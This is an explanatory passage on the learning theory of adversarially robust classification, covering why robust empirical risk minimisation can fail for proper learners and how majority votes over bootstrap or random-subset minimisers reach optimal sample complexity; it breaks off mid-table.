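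The proof has a gap in the step from single neurons to the network. The network's output on a region depends on which neurons fire at the same point, and the corrupted outputs of the individual neurons don't determine this. Suppose the region is the interval from −1 to 1, and a network outputs +1 when both of its neurons fire and −1 otherwise. If one neuron fires above 0.5 and the other below −0.5, they never fire together, so the network outputs −1 on the whole region. If one fires above −0.5 and the other below 0.5, both fire at 0, so the network outputs +1 there. Each neuron has the corrupted output ⊥ in both cases, but the network's robust loss for the label −1 is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The claimed bound may still be true, but this proof doesn't establish it.

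Another proof that v is finite for a fixed network with Euclidean or ℓ∞ balls also covers ReLU neurons, which output the weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The robust loss is 1 exactly when some z satisfies one of finitely many systems of polynomial inequalities in z, x and the weights. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, we can rewrite this condition as a finite combination of polynomial inequalities in x and the weights alone. A class defined by a fixed combination of this kind, with finitely many parameters, has finite VC dimension. RERM therefore learns these networks in principle, though this argument alone gives no practical sample size.

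Storing weights at finite precision gives a simpler bound on v. If a network has W weights, each stored in 32 bits, there are at most 2^(32W) different networks, so v is at most 32W for any perturbation regions. With ten million weights, this bound is 320 million, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The guarantee is uninformative at such sample sizes, and Yang and colleagues found a large gap between training and test accuracy under attack, which suggests that uniform convergence does not hold there either. Qi and Wilder suspect that networks are easy to attack in practice because people train them on far fewer examples than the theory requires.

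Scale-sensitive bounds are meant to give better guarantees by using the size of the weights and scores instead of the number of classifiers. Many of them use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random noise. To compute it, we attach a random sign to each training example, find the function in the class whose values correlate best with the signs, and average that correlation over all choices of signs.

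Let a linear classifier have b = 0 and a weight vector w with Euclidean norm at most 1, and let the inputs be pictures of 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, so that their Euclidean norm is at most 28. The lowest value of y(w·z) for z in the ball around x is y(w·x) − r‖w‖\*. Without the last term, the Rademacher complexity is at most 28/√n. For a given w, the last term lowers all n values by the same amount, so its contribution depends only on the imbalance between positive and negative random signs. It adds at most rM/(2√n), where M is the largest ‖w‖\* in the class, which is 1 for Euclidean balls and 28 for ℓ∞ balls. With 60,000 examples and r = 0.1, the bound without the last term is 0.114, and robustness adds at most 0.0002 in the Euclidean case and 0.006 in the ℓ∞ case.

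A standard theorem turns this into a guarantee. Fix γ > 0 before seeing the data. With probability at least 1−δ, every classifier in the class has a robust risk of at most

(fraction of training examples whose lowest score is below γ) + (2/γ)·(Rademacher complexity) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For γ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the last two terms add up to about 0.25 with the ℓ∞ balls above. The first term counts every example that the empirical robust risk counts, plus those that the classifier gets right throughout the region by less than γ. The guarantee therefore limits the robust risk of a classifier with large margins on the training data, but it does not show that this risk is close to the lowest in H.

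For networks, the lowest score in a ball has no simple formula. Two 2018 papers address this, *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* by Yin and colleagues and *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* by Khim and Loh. According to Montasser and colleagues, both prove uniform convergence for a carefully constructed surrogate of the robust 0/1 loss. If the surrogate is never below the robust 0/1 loss, a network with a low surrogate risk also has a low robust risk. But a robust network can still have a high surrogate loss, so minimising the surrogate may not select the most robust network in the class, even with unlimited data.

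## Why minimising the empirical robust loss can fail

Montasser and colleagues built their classes with d = 1 and arbitrarily large v from classifiers that all agree at the training inputs but make mistakes at different points around them. They then combined such classes into a single class of VC dimension 1 on which every proper learner, including RERM, fails.

### Two examples and four classifiers

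Let U(x) be the interval [x − 1, x + 1], and take the two examples (0, +1) and (10, +1). Their regions, [−1, 1] and [9, 11], are disjoint. Each of four classifiers labels every point +1 except its own hidden points, which it labels −1. The first digit of a classifier's name is 1 if it has a hidden point in [−1, 1], and the second digit is 1 if it has one in [9, 11].

| Classifier | Label of 0.3 | Label of 0.6 | Label of 10.3 | Label of 10.6 | Robust loss on (0, +1) | Robust loss on (10, +1) |
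|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h_00 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| h_10 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| h_01 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| h_11 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns contain all four patterns of losses, so the robust loss class shatters the two examples. But the class itself has VC dimension 1. It shatters the single point 0.3, which h_10 labels −1 and the others label +1. It cannot shatter two points, because at most one classifier labels any given point −1. Shattering them would take two classifiers that label the first point −1, one for each label of the second.

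The construction works for any number m of examples with disjoint regions. Each string of m zeros and ones has its own classifier, which has a hidden point in the region around x_i whenever the i-th digit is 1. No two classifiers share a hidden point, so the VC dimension is still 1. All 2^m patterns of losses occur, and since there are only 2^m classifiers, v is exactly m.

This is consistent with Sauer's lemma, by which a class with d = 1 can label N points in at most N + 1 ways. For the ordinary loss, m examples involve only m points, so at most m + 1 loss patterns are possible. Here the losses depend on m·2^(m−1) hidden points, so the lemma's bound is large enough to permit all 2^m patterns.

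The argument assumes that the loss on (x, y) depends on the classifier only at x, which is false for the robust loss. If the adversary had to use one fixed replacement for each input, say 0.3 for 0 and 10.3 for 10, then h_11 would have no loss on either example, and only three loss patterns would remain. The fourth appears because the adversary can choose a different replacement for each classifier, using 0.3 against h_10 and 0.6 against h_11.

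### Choosing which examples to sacrifice

The large v alone does not make this class hard to learn, because the learner can return the classifier that always answers +1, as in the earlier example with U(x) = {0, x}.

To construct a hard problem, Montasser and colleagues start with 3m examples, all labelled +1, and keep only the classifiers with exactly m hidden points. Each remaining classifier has a robust loss of 1 on m of the examples and 0 on the other 2m. There is one classifier for every possible choice of m examples.

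Pick 2m of the examples at random and let D be the uniform distribution on them. The classifier that makes robust errors only on the other m examples has zero robust risk, so the problem is realizable. The learner knows the class and the regions, but not which 2m examples were picked. It sees m draws from D and has to return a member of the class.

For m = 1, there are three examples and three classifiers, and D is uniform on two of the examples. Suppose the learner draws the first example. It can rule out the classifier that is not robust there, but the other example in D's support is equally likely to be the second or the third. The training labels don't help, because they are all +1 and every classifier outputs +1 at all three inputs. The learner therefore chooses the wrong classifier half the time. A wrong choice has a robust risk of 1/2, so the average robust risk is 1/4.

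The same bound holds for every m. Suppose the sample contains s different examples, where s is at most m. Of the 3m − s unseen examples, 2m − s can occur under D, and the sample does not indicate which. Each unseen example therefore can occur with probability (2m − s)/(3m − s), which is at least 1/2. Every seen example can occur. So on average, at least m/2 of the m sacrificed examples can occur. Each of those has probability 1/(2m) under D, so the average robust risk is at least 1/4.

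This is an average over the random choice of D as well as over the sample, so at least one fixed D gives an average of 1/4 or more. Let q be the probability, for this D, that the robust risk exceeds 1/8. The average is at most q + (1 − q)/8, because the risk is never above 1. For this to reach 1/4, q must be at least 1/7. **Every proper learner that sees m examples therefore has a robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 on some realizable distribution.**

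The figure of 1/7 is cautious, because a classifier in this class sacrifices at most m of the 2m examples that can occur. Its robust risk is therefore at most 1/2, and with that bound the same calculation gives 1/3. With large samples, failure is almost certain. For m = 1,000, the learner typically sees about 787 different examples. If its classifier sacrifices 1,000 of the 2,213 unseen examples, about 548 of those sacrificed can occur, so the robust risk is close to 0.27 nearly every time, even though the empirical robust risk is 0.

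A classifier that always answers +1 would have zero robust risk for any choice of the 2m examples, but it is not in the class. An improper learner can still return it, and a vote among robust minimisers succeeds on every class of finite VC dimension.

Finite regions limit the size of the construction, because each region has to contain (3m−1 choose m−1) hidden points, which is about ten million for m = 10. If regions can contain k points, the construction works for m up to roughly a third of log₂ k. As Montasser and colleagues point out, proper learners therefore sometimes need a number of examples that grows with log k, whatever the VC dimension. For the 784-pixel pictures described earlier, a region can contain up to 51^784 points, which is enough to construct a class of VC dimension 1 on which every proper learner fails when given 1,600 examples.

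### One class for every sample size

So far, each m needs its own class. Each class is finite and its v is less than 3m, so RERM learns it from a larger sample. To show that proper learning can be impossible, Montasser and colleagues combine these classes into one.

The construction uses infinitely many blocks of inputs in the same space. Block m contains 3m inputs, and the perturbation regions of all inputs in all blocks are disjoint. Let H_m be the class built on block m. The union of these classes would not work, because a classifier built on block 5 would label everything in block 8 with +1. It would have zero robust risk on block 8, and a learner with data from that block could return it.

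To prevent this, each classifier in H_m labels the inputs of every other block −1, so it has a robust loss of 1 on every example outside its own block. If D is uniform on 2m examples from block m, a learner that returns a classifier from another block has a robust risk of 1. The learner would do at least as well by returning any member of H_m, so the lower bound still holds.

The glued class still has VC dimension 1. Shattering a pair requires each point to get −1 from at least two classifiers. A hidden point still gets −1 from only one classifier, so both points would have to be block inputs. Two inputs from the same block always get the same label, and two from different blocks never both get +1, so no pair is shattered.

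Therefore, for every sample size m, there is a distribution on block m for which the learner's robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. This means the glued class is not properly robustly PAC learnable, even in the realizable setting.

The hard distribution changes with the sample size. On a fixed distribution from block m, RERM succeeds once the sample contains all 2m possible examples, because only one classifier in the glued class has zero robust loss on all of them. Montasser and colleagues write that proper learners fail even with an unbounded number of samples. This is true in the PAC sense, which requires one sample size to work for every distribution, but they do not give a single distribution on which RERM fails however large the sample.

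### Changing the training objective

Replacing the quantity that RERM minimises with a different one does not help here. A learner could use a smoother surrogate for the robust 0/1 loss, add a penalty for complicated classifiers, or train on larger regions than the adversary will use. The lower bound still applies, because it holds for any learner that sees m examples and returns a member of the class, even one with unlimited computing time and random choices. The sample does not contain the information about which examples to sacrifice, so no function of the sample can recover it.

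Montasser describes the 2019 result as covering the empirical robust risk and any surrogate for it. For some classes, it helps to compare the learner with the best classifier on slightly larger regions, which is called tolerance. But *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* reports that fully proper learning can be impossible even with tolerance, again at VC dimension 1.

### Is the class too artificial?

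The perturbation regions in this proof can be ordinary balls of one fixed radius, but the hypothesis class is unrealistic. Nobody would train a classifier that outputs +1 everywhere except at a few isolated points, and an attacker might never find those points.

The isolated points are easy to remove. Each hidden point can become a small ball, as long as the balls stay disjoint. At most one classifier assigns −1 to any point in these balls, so the VC dimension does not change. The block inputs can become small balls in the same way. The construction is still artificial in the amount of detail it needs. As m grows, a region of fixed size has to hold more and more hidden balls, so their size must shrink towards zero.

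Bhattacharjee and colleagues answer the objection with a much more familiar class, linear classifiers whose decision boundary lies within a fixed distance W of the origin. They compare this limit to regularisation, the common practice of penalising extreme parameters in training. They prove that for every W > 0 and every dimension above 1, some perturbation map makes this class impossible to learn properly, with the same constants, 1/8 and 1/7, as before.

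The idea is easiest to see in the plane with W = 1 and m = 1. Three arcs of 120 degrees make up a circle of radius 1.5 around the origin. Each arc contains one input with label −1, and the whole arc is that input's perturbation region.

Every boundary line in the class passes within distance 1 of the origin, so it cuts the circle, and the classifier labels part of the circle +1. The classifier therefore has a robust loss on at least one of the three examples. A line exactly 1 from the origin cuts off an arc of about 96 degrees, which fits inside one of the three arcs. If the classifier labels only that side +1, it has a robust loss on just one example. For each of the three examples, some classifier has a robust loss on that example alone, so the learner has to make the same guess as before.

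For larger m, the construction has four steps:

1. Take a sphere of radius (1+β)W around the origin, where β is a small positive number. In the plane, this is a circle.
2. Divide it into as many pieces as there are ways to choose m of the 3m examples, and assign one such choice T to each piece. For m = 2, there are 15 pieces.
3. Let U(x_i) be the union of all pieces whose set T contains i. For m = 2, each region consists of 5 pieces.
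4. Label all 3m examples −1.

Every classifier in the class labels some point of the sphere +1. If that point lies in the piece for T, it belongs to the perturbation regions of all m examples in T, so the classifier has robust loss 1 on each of them. Every classifier therefore has robust loss 1 on at least m examples. The lower bound also requires, for every T, a classifier that has robust loss 1 only on the examples in T. The size of the sphere matters for this last requirement.

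A half-space whose boundary just touches the smaller sphere of radius W cuts a cap off the larger one. The cap contains the points of the larger sphere within distance W√(2β(1+β)) of the cap's centre. This distance shrinks as β does, so more caps fit on the sphere. Bhattacharjee and colleagues choose centres more than twice this distance apart until no more will fit, and assign every point of the sphere to its nearest centre. Each piece then contains the whole cap around its centre, so the corresponding half-space labels no points outside that piece as +1. If there are too many pieces, they merge some.

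The construction uses a sphere of a different radius for each sample size, so the regions for different sample sizes do not interfere and one perturbation map covers every sample size. The class needs no adjustment this time, because each bounded linear classifier already has robust loss 1 on at least m examples on every sphere.

These regions are as strange as the classifiers in the first construction, since each one is a collection of scattered pieces and two neighbouring inputs can have very different regions. In the plane, m = 10 requires about 30 million arcs, and the larger circle's radius can exceed W by only about 5 parts in 10^15. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the regions combinatorial and think them unlikely to arise in practice. If the regions are instead balls of a fixed radius, v is at most p + 1 for linear classifiers, so RERM succeeds.

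### What the bound on the boundary does

The sphere construction needs the limit W. Without it, a half-space with a distant boundary could label the whole sphere −1 and have zero robust risk. If D is uniform on all 3m examples, RERM may still return a classifier that incurs robust loss on m unseen ones, but a better proper learner could choose the distant half-space.

A result in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* shows that this is no accident. It concerns the projection number of a class, which measures how well a member of the class can imitate a majority vote among other members. It is the smallest whole number K ≥ 2 such that, for every finite collection of classifiers from the class (repeats allowed), some member agrees with the majority wherever fewer than 1/K of the collection disagree with it. If K is finite, a proper learner succeeds for every perturbation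 map in the realizable setting, with a number of examples of order

(K·d·log K + log(1/δ))/ε.

For the class of all half-spaces together with the two constant classifiers, K is at most p + 2. If fewer than 1/(p + 2) of the collection disagree with the majority at each of p + 2 points, these shares add up to less than 1, so some classifier in the collection agrees with the majority at all of the points. By Kirchberger's theorem, two sets of points can be separated by a half-space if every p + 2 of the points can be. Some half-space or constant classifier therefore agrees with the majority everywhere the definition requires.

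Linear classifiers are thus properly learnable in the realizable setting for every perturbation map if their boundaries may lie anywhere. With the restriction on the boundary, their projection number is infinite. This can be shown with one classifier for each piece of the sphere, each labelling only part of its own piece +1. At every point of the sphere, at most one of these classifiers disagrees with the majority label of −1, but no bounded linear classifier labels the whole sphere −1. The hidden-point class has an infinite projection number for the same reason, since the majority of H_m labels all the hidden points +1, but no member of the class does so while also labelling the inputs of block m correctly.

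### Natural classes with natural regions

One of the two impossibility proofs uses natural regions and an artificial class, and the other uses a natural class and artificial regions. Neither covers a natural class with natural regions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that RERM may succeed if the class and the regions are well behaved together, but leave open what the right condition is and whether a useful one exists. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether proper and improper learners differ for neural networks of interest.

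For a fixed network with sign or ReLU neurons and Euclidean or ℓ∞ balls, v is finite, so RERM cannot fail at every sample size. It could still need far more examples than an improper learner. The hidden-point construction does not show whether it does. A large enough network can reproduce the construction's classifiers with small balls in place of points, but it can usually also output +1 everywhere, and adding that classifier to H_m makes the problem on block m trivial. The lower bound for proper learners depends on which classifiers are missing from the class, so a richer class may be easier for a proper learner that chooses well among the minimisers.

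Montasser likens this theoretical failure to what happens in practice, where adversarial training often gives a low empirical robust risk but a high robust risk, as in the CIFAR-10 results of Yang and colleagues. RERM would produce such a gap on the hidden-point class, but training on too few images could also produce one, so the gap is weak evidence that the same mechanism causes both failures.

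## Learning by a vote among robust minimisers

The impossibility results for proper learners leave a way out, because a majority vote among members of H need not belong to H. Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that voting always works. For every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation map, they construct an improper learner that comes as close as we like to the lowest robust risk in H. In the realizable setting, it needs a number of examples of order

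(d·d\*·log(d·d\*/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε,

where d\* is the dual VC dimension of H, which can be exponentially larger than d. Two preprints of 2026 remove both d\* and the first logarithm, using much simpler votes.

### The dual VC dimension

The dual VC dimension d\* swaps the roles of points and classifiers in the VC dimension. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers in H that points can shatter, meaning that for every way of assigning −1 and +1 to the classifiers, there is a point at which they output those labels. For thresholds, d\* = 1. A single threshold outputs both labels, but no two thresholds can be shattered, because if s < t, there is no point at which h_s outputs −1 and h_t outputs +1.

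Patrick Assouad showed in 1983 that d\* is at most 2^(d+1) − 1. Suppose instead that points shatter 2^(d+1) classifiers, and assign each classifier a different string of d + 1 signs. For each position j, there is a point x_j at which each of these classifiers outputs the j-th sign of its string. The classifiers then produce all 2^(d+1) labellings of x_1, …, x_(d+1), so H shatters d + 1 points, which is impossible.

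Montasser describes a class that reaches this maximum. It has a large number of classifiers, and one point for each choice of a label and a set of at most 2^d − 1 dissenters. At that point, the dissenters output the opposite label and all the other classifiers output the chosen one. When any 2^(d+1) − 1 of the classifiers are divided into two groups, the smaller group has at most 2^d − 1 members, so at some point its members are the dissenters. The points therefore shatter the whole set of 2^(d+1) − 1 classifiers. The VC dimension is still only d, because shattering d + 1 points would require 2^(d+1) classifiers, with 2^d of them outputting each label at every one of those points, and no point has that many dissenters.

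With d = 10, this class has d\* = 2,047, so d·d\* is 20,470. In many familiar classes, d\* grows more slowly with d. It is at most d for half-spaces and at most polynomial in d for feed-forward networks of sign neurons.

### The learner of 2019

In the realizable setting, the learner of Montasser and colleagues has four steps. Let s be a subsample size of order d.

1. Run RERM on every subsample of s training examples. This produces a pool of at most (en/s)^s classifiers.
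2. List the points in the perturbation regions of the training examples, and give each point the label of its example. There may be infinitely many, but points with the same label are interchangeable if every classifier in the pool treats them alike, so one of each kind is enough. By Sauer's lemma, with points and classifiers swapped, the number of kinds grows at most like the d\*-th power of the size of the pool.
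3. Run boosting on this list. In each round, the learner picks a classifier from the pool whose weighted error on the list is below 1/3, and then raises the weight of the points that this classifier got wrong.
4. Return the majority vote of the classifiers picked in step 3.

The pool always contains a suitable classifier for step 3. By the ordinary theory, for any weights there are s points on the list such that every classifier in H that labels them correctly has a weighted error below 1/3. Each of those points lies in the region of some training example. Running RERM on those training examples gives a classifier that is correct throughout their regions, including at the s points, so its weighted error is below 1/3. Step 1 has already put this classifier in the pool.

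After enough rounds, every point of every training region is classified correctly by at least 5/9 of the picked classifiers, so the vote has an empirical robust risk of 0. The vote lies outside H, so this alone does not show that its robust risk is low. Montasser and colleagues therefore use sample compression, which bounds the risk of a classifier that depends on only a few of its training examples. They first shorten the vote by drawing on the order of d\* of its members at random. Some such draw changes the share of correct votes by less than 1/18 at every point, which keeps it above 1/2. The shortened vote depends on k training examples, where k is of order d·d\*.

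There are at most n^k ways to choose k examples in order. For each choice, the other n − k examples are independent of the resulting vote, so a vote with robust risk above ε makes no robust errors on them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(n−k). Summing this bound over all the choices gives the sample complexity above, including the factor d·d\*.

The learner is also extremely slow. By Montasser's count, it calls RERM on the order of n^d times, which is about 10^40 calls for d = 10 and n = 10,000.

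### Few minimisers err at the same point

The 2026 proofs avoid compression by using a fact about RERM itself. Let ĥ_S be the output of RERM on a random sample S of n examples in the realizable setting. For a fresh example (x, y), we can ask for

- the probability that ĥ_S errs somewhere in U(x);
- the highest probability, over all points z in U(x), that ĥ_S errs at z.

For the first probability, the adversary chooses z after seeing the classifier, whereas for the second it must choose one z for all samples. On the hard distributions for proper learners, the first probability stays large on average no matter how large n is. Montasser proves that the second is small for most examples. For every θ between 0 and 1, **the probability that U(x) contains a point where at least a fraction θ of the minimisers err is at most c·d/(θ²n)**, where c is a universal constant.

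The hidden-point class shows how different the two probabilities can be. When m = 1,000, D is uniform on 2,000 of the 3,000 examples. If the learner gets 1,000 draws, keeps about half of them and runs RERM with random tie-breaking, its classifier has a robust risk of about 0.30. But no two classifiers in the class share a hidden point, so at most one of any three different minimisers errs at any given point. Their majority vote therefore has a robust risk of 0.

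The general proof starts with a fixed rule that picks one point from the region of each labelled example. On these points, RERM is a version of ERM, because its output is right at the chosen point of every training example. The losses at the chosen points also form a class of VC dimension at most d. By classical theory, the probability that ĥ_S errs at the chosen point of a fresh example is therefore at most of order d·log(n/d)/n.

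We can choose any rule, so we use one that picks the point in each region where the minimisers err most often, or very nearly so if there is no worst point. This rule depends on D and on RERM but not on the sample, so the classical bound still holds. This reasoning would fail for a single minimiser, because its worst point changes with the sample.

Montasser avoids the factor log(n/d) by using a newer theorem for the ordinary loss. The majority-of-three result of Rawal and Zhivotovskiy also relies on this theorem. The theorem shows that the squared probability that ERM errs at a fresh example is at most c·d/n on average. The θ² in the bound comes from this square.

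### Voting over bootstrap samples

Montasser builds the vote by bagging, a method that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. The learner repeats three steps:

1. Pick a number t at random from n/4 to n − 1.
2. Draw t examples, with replacement, from the first t training examples. Such a draw is called a bootstrap sample.
3. Run RERM on the bootstrap sample.

After a number of repetitions of order d\* + log(1/δ), it returns the majority vote of the resulting classifiers.

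To analyse the vote, Montasser first considers all possible bootstrap samples and counts leave-one-out mistakes. A mistake on example i means that the vote formed from bootstrap samples of the other n − 1 examples has a robust loss on example i. There is then a point z in U(x_i) at which at least half of the minimisers err.

If we instead draw n − 1 times from all n examples, we miss example i with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent. So at least 1/(2e) of all minimisers, about 18 per cent, err at z. The bound on a fraction θ of minimisers holds for any realizable distribution, including the uniform distribution on these n examples. Setting θ = 1/(2e) implies that at most order d examples have such a point. The number of leave-one-out mistakes is therefore at most a multiple of d, however large n is.

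### Keeping each example with probability 1/2

Steve Hanneke and Amirreza Shaeiri use a different vote, which they call binomial bagging, in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. They keep each training example with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and run RERM on the examples that remain. The exact vote averages over all 2^n subsets of the n training examples. They require RERM to return the same classifier whenever it receives the same examples, in any order.

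With this vote, the leave-one-out bound has an explicit constant and a proof that needs nothing beyond Sauer's lemma. **If some classifier in H has no robust loss on any of the n examples, the vote makes at most 60d leave-one-out mistakes.**

Let q be the number of these mistakes. For each mistake i, choose a point z_i in U(x_i) that the vote without example i mislabels, and call z_i the witness of i. Let h_A be the output of RERM on a subset A of the sample.

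The first step shows that many subsets produce classifiers with many errors. There are 2^(n−1) subsets without example i, and at least half of them give a classifier that mislabels z_i. That is at least a quarter of all 2^n subsets. On average over all subsets, h_A therefore mislabels at least q/4 of the q witnesses. Let g be the fraction of subsets for which h_A mislabels at least q/5 witnesses. Since h_A never mislabels more than q, the average is at most

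g·q + (1 − g)·q/5.

For this to reach q/4, g must be at least 1/16.

The second step shows that any one pattern with many errors is rare. If q ≥ d, classifiers in H can produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns of right and wrong answers on the witnesses. If we divide the subsets counted by g among these patterns, at least one pattern with q/5 or more errors must come from a fraction of at least 1/(16·(eq/d)^d) of all subsets.

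But if A contains example i, then h_A is right throughout U(x_i), and so at z_i. Every subset that produces the pattern must therefore leave out each example whose witness the pattern marks as wrong. There are at least q/5 such examples, and a random subset leaves them all out with probability at most 2^(−q/5). Comparing the two fractions gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially in q, and the right side grows only like a power of q. At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16·163^d, which is smaller for every d ≥ 1. The inequality therefore fails at q = 60d and for every larger q, so q is less than 60d. If d = 0, H has only one classifier and the vote makes no mistakes.

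For d = 1 and n = 10,000, the vote makes at most 60 leave-one-out mistakes, or 0.6 per cent of the examples. Counting the patterns exactly, as q + 1, lowers the limit to 48. The regions can have any shape and contain any number of points.

The bound on leave-one-out mistakes also bounds the average robust risk, because any one of n independent draws from D can be treated as the fresh example and the rest as the training sample. With 9,999 training examples, the vote's robust risk is at most 0.6 per cent on average, even for the glued class of VC dimension 1, which no proper learner can learn. With d = 10 the limit rises to 6 per cent, and for samples of 60d examples or fewer the bound is trivial.

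### From an average to high probability

Even with an average of 0.6 per cent, the vote can do badly on occasional samples. Markov's inequality limits the probability of a bad sample, but it gives a robust risk bound of order d/(δn), so halving δ would double the number of examples needed. Both preprints reduce the dependence on δ to log(1/δ), using a technique that Aden-Ali and colleagues published in 2023 for the ordinary loss.

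We train a separate vote f_t on the first t examples for every t from n/4 to n − 1, rather than one vote on the whole sample. We test each f_t on example t + 1 and analyse the total number of mistakes in two ways.

If we go through the sample in order, f_t is chosen before example t + 1 is seen, so the probability that f_t makes a mistake on that example is the robust risk of f_t. The sum of these risks is therefore unlikely to be much larger than the number of mistakes we observe.

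Working backwards through the examples, suppose we know which t + 1 came first but not their order. Each of these is equally likely to be the last, so f_t makes a mistake on the last one with probability at most 60d/(t + 1). Adding this up over all t shows that the expected number of mistakes is at most 60d·ln 4, or about 83d, and the actual number is unlikely to be much larger.

By these two arguments, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average robust risk of the votes f_t is at most of order (d + log(1/δ))/n. The learner returns the majority vote of all the f_t. If this majority vote errs at some point of U(x), at least half of the f_t err at the same point, so each of those has robust loss 1 on the example. The robust risk of the majority vote is therefore at most twice the average robust risk of the f_t.

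If we put the 60 into the constants Montasser works out for this step, then for d = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the final vote has a robust risk of at most about 5.3 per cent with probability at least 95 per cent.

### The optimal rates

Solving for n gives the sample complexities. For every perturbation map, the number of examples that suffices is of order

- **(d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable setting;**
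- **(d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting.**

These are the rates for the ordinary loss, so the classical lower bounds show that no guarantee covering every perturbation map can improve on them.

The guarantee for the vote does not depend on the size of the regions. By contrast, for the 784-pixel pictures with up to 51^784 points in each region, the general guarantee for a single run of RERM required thousands of times as many examples as ordinary learning. The vote's guarantee is also linear in d, which confirms a conjecture that Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro made in 2022.

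Both preprints prove the realizable rate, but only Hanneke and Shaeiri's reaches the optimal agnostic rate. Hanneke and Shaeiri say that Montasser's appeared slightly earlier, and that they obtained their results independently before it became public.

### When no classifier is perfect

Montasser handles the agnostic setting by reducing it to the realizable one, as in the 2019 paper. One call to RERM finds a largest part of the sample on which some classifier in H has no robust loss. The learner then runs boosting on that part, using the bagging vote in each round, and returns a majority vote of majority votes. With probability at least 1 − δ, its robust risk exceeds the lowest in H by at most a term of order

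√((d·log²n + log(1/δ))/n).

The factor log²n is about 85 for n = 10,000. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2023) gives a general reduction from agnostic to realizable learning, but Hanneke and Shaeiri note that it would lose logarithmic factors too.

Hanneke and Shaeiri avoid a reduction by keeping the vote counts. A plain majority vote is not accurate enough in the agnostic setting, because its robust loss can be twice the average loss of the voters. If the best classifier in H has a robust risk of 0.2, a factor-of-two guarantee only ensures a robust risk of at most 0.4.

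The score of a point is the fraction of subset minimisers that label it +1. The score loss on an example is the largest fraction of minimisers that err at any one point of its region. Feige and colleagues used this loss for mixtures. Hanneke and Shaeiri first bound the total leave-one-out score loss. Let r be the fewest robust mistakes that any member of H makes on the sample.

Let A be a random subset of the sample, and fix the witnesses at which the score loss is largest. On the examples in A, h_A makes no more robust mistakes than the best classifier for the whole sample, which makes r/2 there on average. h_A may make more mistakes outside A. The difference between the two counts is a sum in which each error has a random sign, plus if the example is outside A and minus if it is inside. For a class of VC dimension d, such a sum is at most of order √(dn) on average, even if we choose the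 classifier after seeing the signs. The total score loss is therefore at most r plus a term of order √(dn).

That last term grows with n, so it would prevent the better rate possible when the best robust risk is small. Hanneke and Shaeiri remove it by ignoring the first α of the score loss on each example, where α is a small number that appears only in the proof. If k examples have a score loss above α, the total excess is at most C√(dk) − αk, which is at most C²d/(4α) for every k.

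To turn scores into labels, the learner chooses a threshold u and predicts +1 where the score is at least u. For an example labelled −1, thresholds up to the highest score in its region cause a robust mistake. The share of thresholds between 0 and 1 that fail on the example therefore equals its score loss, and the same holds for examples labelled +1. Averaged over all these thresholds, the robust risk equals the expected score loss, so at least one threshold does no worse than that average.

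In the full algorithm, the learner averages the scores from votes trained on the first t examples, for t from about n/3 to 2n/3. It then uses the last third of the sample to pick the threshold with the lowest empirical robust risk. This choice adds little error because thresholds have VC dimension 1.

If R\* is the lowest robust risk in H, then with probability at least 1 − δ the result has a robust risk of at most

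R\* + C·(√(R\*·(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n).

When R\* = 0, only the last term remains, which gives the realizable rate. When R\* = 0.01, the square root is a tenth of its value at R\* = 1. The learner doesn't need R\* or d as inputs.

The evidence is stronger for the realizable rate, which has two separate proofs. The counting argument is short enough to check by hand. The optimal agnostic rate rests on one preprint, which takes its threshold lemma from another preprint of August 2026. Montasser discloses that ChatGPT Pro and Codex helped develop the proofs, and Hanneke and Shaeiri write that their main ideas emerged while working with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5.

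### How many minimisers the vote needs

The exact binomial vote requires 2^n runs of RERM, so in practice the learner has to sample subsets. At a fixed point, a few dozen randomly chosen voters usually give a good estimate of the fraction that err. But the adversary can search the region for a point where the chosen voters happen to do badly, so the estimate has to be accurate at every point at once.

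This is uniform convergence with points and classifiers swapped, so d\* replaces d. With probability at least 1 − δ, on the order of (d\* + log(1/δ))/τ² voters are enough to estimate the fraction of errors at every point to within τ. To allow for this estimation error, both preprints count an example as bad if at least a quarter of the exact vote errs at some point in its region. This changes the leave-one-out bounds only by constants.

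Since d\* affects only the number of voters, a class with a very large d\* makes the vote slower to compute but does not require more training data. The three improper learners differ greatly in the number of RERM calls they make in the realizable setting:

| Learner | Order of the number of RERM calls |
|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues, 2019 | n^d |
| Montasser, 2026 | d\* + log(1/δ) |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, with sampled subsets | n·(d\* + log(n/δ)) |

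Hanneke and Shaeiri need the extra factor n because they approximate a separate vote for each t, whereas Montasser draws t at random for each voter. In both 2026 methods, the runs do not depend on each other and can be done in parallel on many computers, unlike boosting rounds, which must be done one after another.

For the ordinary loss, three runs of ERM are enough. Montasser proves that no fixed number is enough for the robust loss. For every d and every sample size, he constructs a family of classes with VC dimension d and d\* = 2^(d+1) − 1. The learner knows the family but can learn about the particular class only by calling RERM. **If the learner makes fewer than d\* calls, then for some class in the family and some realizable distribution, its robust risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3.** For d = 10, 2,046 calls are not enough at any sample size.

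The construction uses the class with at most 2^d − 1 dissenters at each point. For d = 1, that is at most one dissenter, and d\* = 3. Suppose the learner has made two calls and received f_1 and f_2. Consider the point with majority label +1 at which f_1 dissents, and the point with majority label −1 at which f_2 dissents.

| Point | f_1 | f_2 | Every other classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority +1, f_1 dissents | −1 | +1 | +1 |
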